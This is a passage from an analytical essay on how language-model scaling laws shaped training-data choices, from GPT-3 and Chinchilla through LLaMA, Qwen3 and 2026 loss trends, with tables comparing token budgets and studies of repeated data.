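He was also less optimistic about collecting text on a very large scale. He wrote that well over half of Common Crawl was corrupt, and that enlarging WebText by several orders of magnitude would mean accepting worse pages. To select better pages, he suggested using votes from sites other than Reddit and patterns of human traffic, and discarding pages whose text a language model predicted unusually well or badly. His phrase "not hard" therefore referred to a moderately larger WebText. He collected no new web text and ran all his experiments on an existing set of news sentences.

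### How OpenAI read the earlier work

Kaplan and colleagues knew of all these studies. They began their January 2020 paper by remarking that the world's text offers "a wealth of data". They noted that the Baidu team had found that the text needed grows faster than model size, whereas their own results showed it growing more slowly, but they didn't explain the difference. The two groups used different networks and different precautions against overfitting, which may account for some of it. Kaplan and colleagues said only that there were "some parallels" with Komatsuzaki's paper, including the shape of the learning curves.

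"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) states near the end that "big models may be more important than big data," which follows from the paper's exponents. It then calls for research on splitting large models across many processors, but not for larger datasets.

At the time, Komatsuzaki's rule and OpenAI's would have looked fairly similar. They call for the same amount of text for a model of about 9 billion parameters, and OpenAI's calls for more below that size. The largest language models announced by February 2020 had 11 billion and 17 billion parameters, excluding designs like Google's that use only part of the network for each word. The rules give clearly different amounts only at the scale of GPT-3. The next table shows the number of tokens that each published rule implies for two sizes of model, with Baidu's word counts converted at 0.75 words per token.

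| Rule | What it was for | 1 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2019 | Matching a model to a dataset | 1.3 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| Komatsuzaki, 2019 | Dividing compute | 5 billion | 0.9 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Avoiding overfitting | 23 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Dividing compute | 20 billion | 0.14 trillion |
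| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Dividing compute | 20 billion | 3.7 trillion |

For a model of GPT-3's size, OpenAI's rule for dividing compute gives by far the least text. In hindsight it looks like the outlier, and its disagreement with the other rules arguably should have worried people.

That argument is weaker than the table suggests. Only two of the four earlier rules were about dividing compute, and OpenAI's was based on far more experiments than Komatsuzaki's. The Baidu figure is close to Chinchilla's partly by luck, because it extrapolates from a rough starting point (a billion words for a billion parameters) across a 175-fold increase in model size and a change of network design. The same rule gives a figure that is much too low for a model of 1 billion parameters. Someone choosing among these rules in early 2020 had good reason to choose OpenAI's.

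### Abundance in the GPT-3 paper

Later in 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that Common Crawl contained nearly a trillion words, "sufficient to train our largest models without ever updating on the same sequence twice". A trillion words is about 1.3 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the one trillion tokens that would have suited GPT-3's compute. OpenAI therefore knew of enough text, by its own estimate, when it trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

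In the paper's next sentence, OpenAI warns that Common Crawl text with little or no filtering tends to be of lower quality than curated collections. The team's weighting of its sources fits this view. It thought it had plenty of text but a limited amount of good text.

The finished model also gave OpenAI no reason to doubt the scaling laws. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's loss with the 2020 trend, extended by two orders of magnitude of compute, and found only a slight departure, if any. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's poor split of compute between model size and training text raised its loss by just 0.016 nats. Kaplan and colleagues had found that repeated runs of the same small model differed by about 0.02, so an increase of 0.016 would have been very hard to see in one run with nothing to compare it to.

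Researchers couldn't have found the problem by comparing the smaller GPT-3 models either, because OpenAI trained every version on the same 300 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version had 23 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, only because of that fixed amount. To measure the benefit of more text, the team would have had to train one of the larger models on a different amount.

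OpenAI's confidence in the rule seems to have grown that year. In October, Henighan and colleagues wrote that their results for images, video and mathematics "strongly" suggested that text and other data should grow more slowly than models, even allowing for significant errors. They also suggested that the balance might change near the point where the laws contradict each other.

### What forecasters and other developers assumed

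Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed both scaling-law papers with OpenAI's team, who thank her in each. In 2020 she circulated the biological anchors report, a long draft forecast of when transformative AI might become affordable. To estimate the cost of training, she assumed that the amount of data a model needs grows as roughly the 0.8th power of its number of parameters.

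Under that assumption, ten times the compute means 3.6 times the parameters and 2.8 times the data, which is much closer to equal growth than OpenAI's 5.4 and 1.9. The difference probably doesn't mean she doubted OpenAI's result, because her exponent is close to the 0.74 in OpenAI's own rule for avoiding overfitting, and both concern how much data a model needs to be trained properly.

In 2021, researchers at NVIDIA estimated how long it would take to train a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the optimal amount for a model of that size was 21.2 trillion tokens, 47 times as many.

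Some developers did train models on far more text than they needed under OpenAI's rule. Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang released GPT-J in 2021, with 6 billion parameters and about 400 billion training tokens, or 67 per parameter. This may not have been an early rejection of the 2020 law, because the ratio was also far above the 5 that Komatsuzaki had recommended, and OpenAI had trained its own 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about 45 tokens per parameter.

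Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers often trained small models for a long time because their hardware couldn't hold larger ones, and that smaller models are cheaper to run. Researchers could accept OpenAI's rule and still depart from it for these reasons. A clearer sign of doubt would have been a large model, trained at great expense, with fewer parameters and more text than the rule called for. Before Chinchilla, no laboratory published one with a ratio of text to parameters close to Chinchilla's.

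### DeepMind's other use for its text

In December 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a model could benefit from text it had never trained on. Their system, RETRO, splits a passage into chunks of 64 tokens and searches a database for passages that resemble the chunk it has just processed. It then uses those passages, along with the text that followed them in their original documents, to help predict the next chunk. This lets a model of modest size draw on a very large collection.

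The text came from a multilingual version of MassiveText with over 5 trillion tokens, 3.4 trillion of them from books. It was more than twice the size of the corpus that DeepMind described for Gopher. For the tests, the team searched a database of about 1.75 trillion tokens, which included only a small sample of the books.

RETRO's advantage over an ordinary model was about what one would expect from ten times the parameters. With 7.5 billion parameters, it did better than Jurassic-1 and Gopher on most parts of the Pile. The benefit also grew with the size of the database. On WikiText-103, a test made of Wikipedia articles, perplexity changed as follows for a smaller model:

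| Text available for retrieval | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| A tenth of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| All of MassiveText used for retrieval | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

Much of the last improvement probably came from copying, because the full database held near-copies of some test articles that RETRO could look up. The gains were small on Curation Corpus, where the system had to predict summaries that weren't in the database. But RETRO did consistently better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily revised after DeepMind collected its text, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement.

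Borgeaud and colleagues proposed retrieval "instead of" enlarging the model and training on more data. They evidently thought the unused text was valuable, but they wanted models to retrieve passages from it. They trained their ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on about 410 billion tokens, as was usual at the time.

Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Jordan Hoffmann are the first three names on both the RETRO and Chinchilla papers. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that retrieval had in effect increased the text a model sees about tenfold, and that its success suggested performance might depend more on the amount of data than people had thought. This is the most explicit link between an earlier result and the revision.

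The RETRO paper doesn't show that DeepMind had known about the unused text for long. It came out only about four months before the Chinchilla paper. Completing over 400 training runs and then training Chinchilla must have taken much of that time or more, so the scaling study was probably under way when the RETRO paper appeared. Some people at DeepMind therefore seem to have suspected by late 2021 that training text mattered more than the 2020 scaling law implied, though the company published Gopher, which was trained on 1.1 tokens per parameter, in the same month as the RETRO paper.

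### Why a shortage seemed remote

Both scaling studies treat text as unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues say in a footnote that they were working in the "infinite data regime", meaning that each run used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. This technical assumption lets researchers use training loss as a fair measure of performance on new text, because the model never sees the same passage twice. It was reasonable for their test runs, but it has no bearing on how long the world's supply of text would last.

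Web crawls available in 2020 contained up to about 3 trillion distinct tokens of passable English. Under the 2020 scaling law, training text grows as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so the best model would not use that much text until compute reached about 40,000 times GPT-3's. Under Chinchilla's rule that model size and training text grow equally, compute only has to reach about nine times GPT-3's, slightly more than Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

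Researchers could hardly have predicted a shortage of text without first changing their minds about its value. Kaplan and colleagues expected the amount of training text to become a problem for their scaling laws eventually, but only at a far larger scale. After finding the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues called for more work on collecting large, high-quality datasets. Later in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast when text might run out.

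### A reasonable mistake or a neglected test?

Laboratories may have known about the unused text and left it alone because the best scaling law they had implied that it would add little. OpenAI's own account is direct evidence of this in its case. Brown and colleagues said they had chosen a larger model and fewer tokens because of the 2020 analysis, and they described the text they could have used in the same paper. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had worked on Gopher, gave the same reason for the models that followed.

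The other explanation is that the field failed to check a rule on which it was spending millions of dollars. When Kaplan and colleagues published their results, they also reported that their own laws contradicted each other, that Baidu's results disagreed with theirs, and that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs. Yet over the next two years OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft and NVIDIA all trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens, and none published a test of whether a different amount would have been better.

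Any of these laboratories had enough compute for such a test. When DeepMind finally compared the two rules directly, it trained two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each. Each used about as much compute as one of the longest runs in OpenAI's 2020 study, and together they used 0.6 percent of GPT-3's compute.

The result might not have convinced them, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula the two models should differ by only about 0.01 nats, half the difference Kaplan and colleagues had seen between identical runs. A clear answer required many runs at several compute budgets. Training ten model sizes at the largest of DeepMind's nine budgets would alone take about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

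Repeating the original study would not have been enough either, because researchers who did check its results reproduced the mistake. Henighan and colleagues used much the same method on other kinds of data and got much the same exponents. Le Scao and colleagues fitted their own law while planning BLOOM, and it gave nearly the same model size and amount of text as OpenAI's. To find the mistake using little compute, a test would have had to count the last layer's compute and shorten the warm-up for small models, and nobody identified those faults until 2024. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided them mostly by training larger models for different lengths of time.

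For GPT-3, the first explanation seems sufficient. OpenAI had a new law supported by a lot of data, acted on it within months, and hedged by using more text than the law called for. The charge of neglect is more convincing for 2021, when compute budgets had come close to the level at which OpenAI expected its laws to fail, and DeepMind had nearly eight times as much text ready as it used for Gopher. DeepMind therefore had both the means and a published reason to vary the amount of text.

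Hindsight distorts the record. Komatsuzaki's paper stands out now because one of its recommendations resembles the 2022 result, while Google's equally public plan to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words looks like a poor use of compute. Readers in 2019 had no way of knowing which to take seriously. Published papers also don't fully show what laboratories believed, since a company that had found a better training recipe would have had reason to keep it private. But it's hard to believe that such a company would then have trained something like MT-NLG.

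Records from inside the laboratories could show which of the two explanations is right. If OpenAI's planning notes from early 2020 showed that the team considered training a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and rejected it because the law predicted a higher loss, that would support the first explanation. The second would be more plausible if nobody ever worked out what such a model would cost, and 300 billion tokens was just a convenient number that others copied. DeepMind's training logs would show when the scaling study began and whether anyone had proposed it before Gopher's run. Recollections recorded after March 2022 are weaker evidence, because people who know how a question turned out tend to remember having suspected the answer.

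## Did later models find the text that Chinchilla called for?

Yes, developers found it within a year. In February 2023 Meta released the LLaMA family of models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Chinchilla. Meta used only publicly available text, most of it from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020. Developers have since trained models on more than 30 trillion tokens. But the later totals include code, other languages, repeated passages and text generated by other models, so they are weaker evidence of how much text laboratories had left unused in 2020.

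### From surplus to scarcity

In July 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posted *chinchilla's wild implications* on the forum LessWrong. The post applied DeepMind's loss formula to several large models and compared the loss attributed to limited model size with the loss attributed to limited training text. For Gopher, the published coefficients give 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text. Nostalgebraist concluded that data, rather than model size, was now limiting progress, and complained that published papers were too vague to show how much text there was.

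With DeepMind's unrounded coefficients, an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a lower loss than Chinchilla, 1.914 against 1.921. The gap is larger with the corrected fit from 2024. The printed coefficients give the opposite order, 1.941 against 1.937, but only because they are rounded. The general argument still holds, because in the corrected fit the loss from Gopher's limited training text is 2.6 times the loss from its limited size.

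Later in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues tried to supply the missing count of available text. The first version of their paper forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites an earlier date from the same work, 2024, for running out of high-quality English text if developers followed Chinchilla's rule and kept enlarging their models.

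In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They now counted a large part of the web as usable, because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections. They also allowed for repetition, which they thought could make a collection as useful as one up to five times its size. These two adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, including repeats.

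The demand projection starts from the largest training sets of the time, about 10 trillion tokens, and assumes they would keep growing 2.4 times a year, reaching about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. A compute-optimal run on the whole effective stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly 160,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

The later date therefore mostly reflects a change of definition. That change also affects how we judge the text available in 2020. OpenAI had treated its unused Common Crawl pages as second-rate, but newer evidence suggests that well-filtered pages of that kind were better than people thought.

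### LLaMA and the crawls of 2017 to 2020

According to Meta's paper on LLaMA, two thirds of the training tokens came from five Common Crawl snapshots made between 2017 and 2020, cleaned with the CCNet program that Facebook had published in 2019. Another 15 percent came from C4, Google's cleaned version of the April 2019 crawl. The largest model was trained on about 1.1 passes through both collections, which implies around 850 billion distinct tokens from the five snapshots and 200 billion from C4. The true total is probably somewhat lower, because the same pages can appear in several crawls.

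Five snapshots and a cleaning program from 2019 yielded almost all of the trillion tokens that would have suited GPT-3's compute. This is the best evidence that the text existed and that OpenAI could have obtained it. OpenAI had drawn on 41 snapshots and kept less than half as many tokens.

It is harder to tell from LLaMA whether the extra text made a better model for the same compute. The 13-billion-parameter version, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. But the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that GPT-3 would do better, with a loss of 2.01 against 2.05 for the smaller model. Something else must have helped, most likely better network design and better-chosen text. The 65-billion-parameter version is closer to Chinchilla, with nearly the same dimensions. It performed about as well, so DeepMind's result didn't depend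 on its private corpus. But Meta didn't train an oversized model on less text for comparison.

### What the larger training sets contain

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, second smallest | 2023 | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| LLaMA, largest | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2, largest | 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 |
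| Llama 3.1, smallest | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for another 2025 model, Llama 4 Scout, but that total includes images and video. OpenAI stopped publishing the size of its main training sets with GPT-4 in 2023, so these figures come from companies that release their models for download. The largest training sets may be much bigger.

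The largest Llama 3.1 model is the most useful later model for testing Chinchilla's projections. At 20 tokens per parameter, its training compute would have been enough to train a model with about 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, and Meta had more tokens than that. About 17 percent of its training tokens were code and 8 percent were in languages other than English. That leaves nearly 12 trillion tokens of mostly English text, including the mathematics and reasoning text that made up a quarter of the whole mix.

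The training data for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, differs more from the unused text available in 2020. It contains 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba used one of its own models to extract trillions of tokens from scanned and formatted documents, and others to write textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Olmo 3's developers found about 9 trillion tokens in Common Crawl after removing duplicates, so a training set four times that size needs other sources or a lot of repetition.

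Web pages written after 2020 don't belong to the old reserve either, but they account for less of the growth than one might expect. Of the 15 trillion tokens in Hugging Face's FineWeb, released in 2024, about three quarters came from crawls made by the end of 2020. Many of those tokens come from repeat captures of the same pages. Still, most of what a developer could download in 2024 was already in the archive when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

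Code is a harder case because it can substitute for prose. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that adding Python to the training text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests of natural language alone. DeepMind had left about 370 billion tokens of code out of Chinchilla's training run. If this result holds for larger models, that code would have been more useful to an English-language model than its small share of the mix suggests.

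### Why small models get so much text

Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens. By Chinchilla's rule, the same compute would suit a model with about 120 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 15 times that much text on a model a fifteenth of that size, giving up some quality to get a model that is much cheaper to run.

The blog post *Large language models aren't trained enough* attributes the difference to what the developer wants. It argues that researchers chasing a record want the cheapest way to train to a given loss, while for a company with a product, the cost of running the model dominates. Such a company has a strong reason to prefer a model that fits on a single chip. Meta gave a similar reason for LLaMA and noted that its 7-billion-parameter version was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

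The effect of running costs on the best split can be worked out from the loss formula. A model performs about 2N operations for each token it processes in use. If it will process T tokens over its lifetime, the total is

C_total = 6ND + 2NT.

Minimising this for a fixed loss gives

α × A / N^α = (1 + T / 3D) × β × B / D^β.

When T is zero, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition. As T grows, the developer should use fewer parameters and more text, so that a smaller text term makes up for the larger size term.

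A smaller model trained on more text could have matched the loss that the corrected formula predicts for GPT-3. If OpenAI had expected to process about 5 trillion tokens in use, the model needing the least compute for training and use combined would have had 20 billion parameters and about 2 trillion training tokens. It would have taken about a fifth of the compute that GPT-3 would need for the same work, but twice as much text as the split that minimizes training compute alone.

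Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are now up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. Besides the cost of serving users, they mention reinforcement learning as a reason. In this later stage of training, a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. The model must generate enormous amounts of text, which a small model does more cheaply.

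A large token count is therefore weak evidence for fixed-compute headroom. It shows that the text existed and that a small model could still improve by training on it, but not that using so much text would give the lowest loss for a given training budget.

### What a second pass is worth

In 2020, OpenAI had only half the text it needed for a compute-optimal run. The easiest way to stretch a corpus is to repeat it, so it matters whether repetition works. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first released in 2023, is based on more than 400 training runs, with models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters trained on subsets of C4 for up to 900 billion tokens. Some experiments fixed the distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes. Others fixed the model size and total training tokens and varied only how much of the text was distinct.

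In one experiment with a fixed amount of training, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. It finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. To describe the whole set of runs, the team replaced D in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Early repeats count almost as much as new text, but the value of each later repeat falls towards zero.

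| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Under this formula, repeating a corpus can never make it worth more than 16 times its size. A developer short of text should also put more of any added compute into extra passes over the text than into parameters. The team tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The model sized by its formula had 27 percent fewer parameters than the one sized by Chinchilla's rule, and reached a lower loss.

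In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that the value of repeating text depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, with 1 to 16 passes over the text. For each model size, they also measured how loss fell with more text when none was repeated. They could then look up how much new text would give the same loss as a run with repeated text, instead of inferring it from a fitted formula.

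A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one at every budget. After that the budgets separated. With eight passes at 5 tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens were worth nothing on average, or did harm. At 300 tokens per parameter they were still worth about 0.65. The number of passes at which repeated tokens average half the value of new ones was roughly

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24,

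or about five passes near Chinchilla's ratio and ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

This is much lower than the value from the 2023 formula, which still counts repeated tokens at nearly 90 percent after five passes. The 2023 formula also can't represent harm from repetition, since it gives every repeat a positive value. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse than the single pass. Nearly all of these had many passes and little distinct text per parameter. The two studies used different model sizes and training methods, which may explain some of the gap.

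Chai and Xiong also offer a reason earlier studies disagreed about large models. When they kept the corpus the same and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. How much repetition hurts depends on the number of extra passes divided by the distinct tokens per parameter.

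Both studies support the idea that OpenAI already had enough text for GPT-3's budget. A 53-billion-parameter model would have needed just under two passes over the 499 billion tokens. At the low end of Chai and Xiong's range, two passes would have been equivalent to about 930 billion new tokens, which raises the predicted loss by 0.002 nats compared with using only new text. The better split between parameters and tokens would have lowered the loss by 0.016 nats. Their models were more than a hundred times smaller, so this is an extrapolation, but the difference between the two effects leaves a lot of room for error.

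However, the repeats would have had to be spread evenly. With the total counts held equal, Chai and Xiong got higher losses when they concentrated the repeats on fewer passages, and much higher losses when they replayed sections of the corpus back to back. OpenAI's original mix, with its about ten passes through WebText2 and Wikipedia, would have concentrated the repeats.

### More text or better text

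Developers also improved the text they had. To measure the effect, Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and changing the training recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times.

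Very little of that 12-fold gain can have come from the quantity of text. A compute-optimal run at 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion. The gain must come mainly from better extraction and selection. A laboratory in 2020 could therefore have benefited from its unused text either by training on more of it or by choosing more carefully which part to train on. Better selection would have helped at small budgets too, where changing the split between parameters and tokens gains almost nothing.

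Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models than for small ones. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training only on good text, while a large model can probably learn from mediocre pages too. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a heavily trained model would have to be trained on it dozens of times.

### The supply in late 2026

The largest training sets had 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would reach about 58 trillion in 2026 if they grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl held 130 trillion tokens of raw text in 2024. If 10 to 40 percent of it is usable, as they assume for deduplicated web text, the archive holds 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens in all languages. The largest disclosed runs are already in that range, so a developer relying on public crawls has used most of the supply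 or soon will.

Companies with their own crawlers can draw on more text. Applying the same percentages to the whole indexed web gives 50 to 200 trillion tokens. That stock grows by at most 10 percent a year, which adds no more than about 20 trillion usable tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded far more text than that in 2024, between 180 and 500 trillion tokens, but much of it is on platforms that outsiders can't easily crawl.

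Text written by models could make up the shortfall, and laboratories already use it widely. Patel and Han didn't test how much of it can be added to a corpus without making models worse. They see no particular reason to think this approach will fail, but they say that if it does, the main source of progress in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) will stall.

The losses that laboratories published in late 2026 show no sign of a stall. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to those measurements. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year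 after that, seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief scientist at Anthropic, then published that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time.

A plot of loss against date can't show whether the acceleration came from new data, more compute or better methods. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. This explanation needs no new text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, followed by a leap. He also relays a concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though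 he doubts this.

OpenAI measured loss on code, so putting more code into the training mix could lower it even if the company had found no new web text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, names the share of code as one of the unglamorous adjustments that may still bring gains, and asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the newer models got more from each unit of compute. Readers could tell how much of the difference came from text only if OpenAI also published how many tokens each model trained on and how many of them were new.
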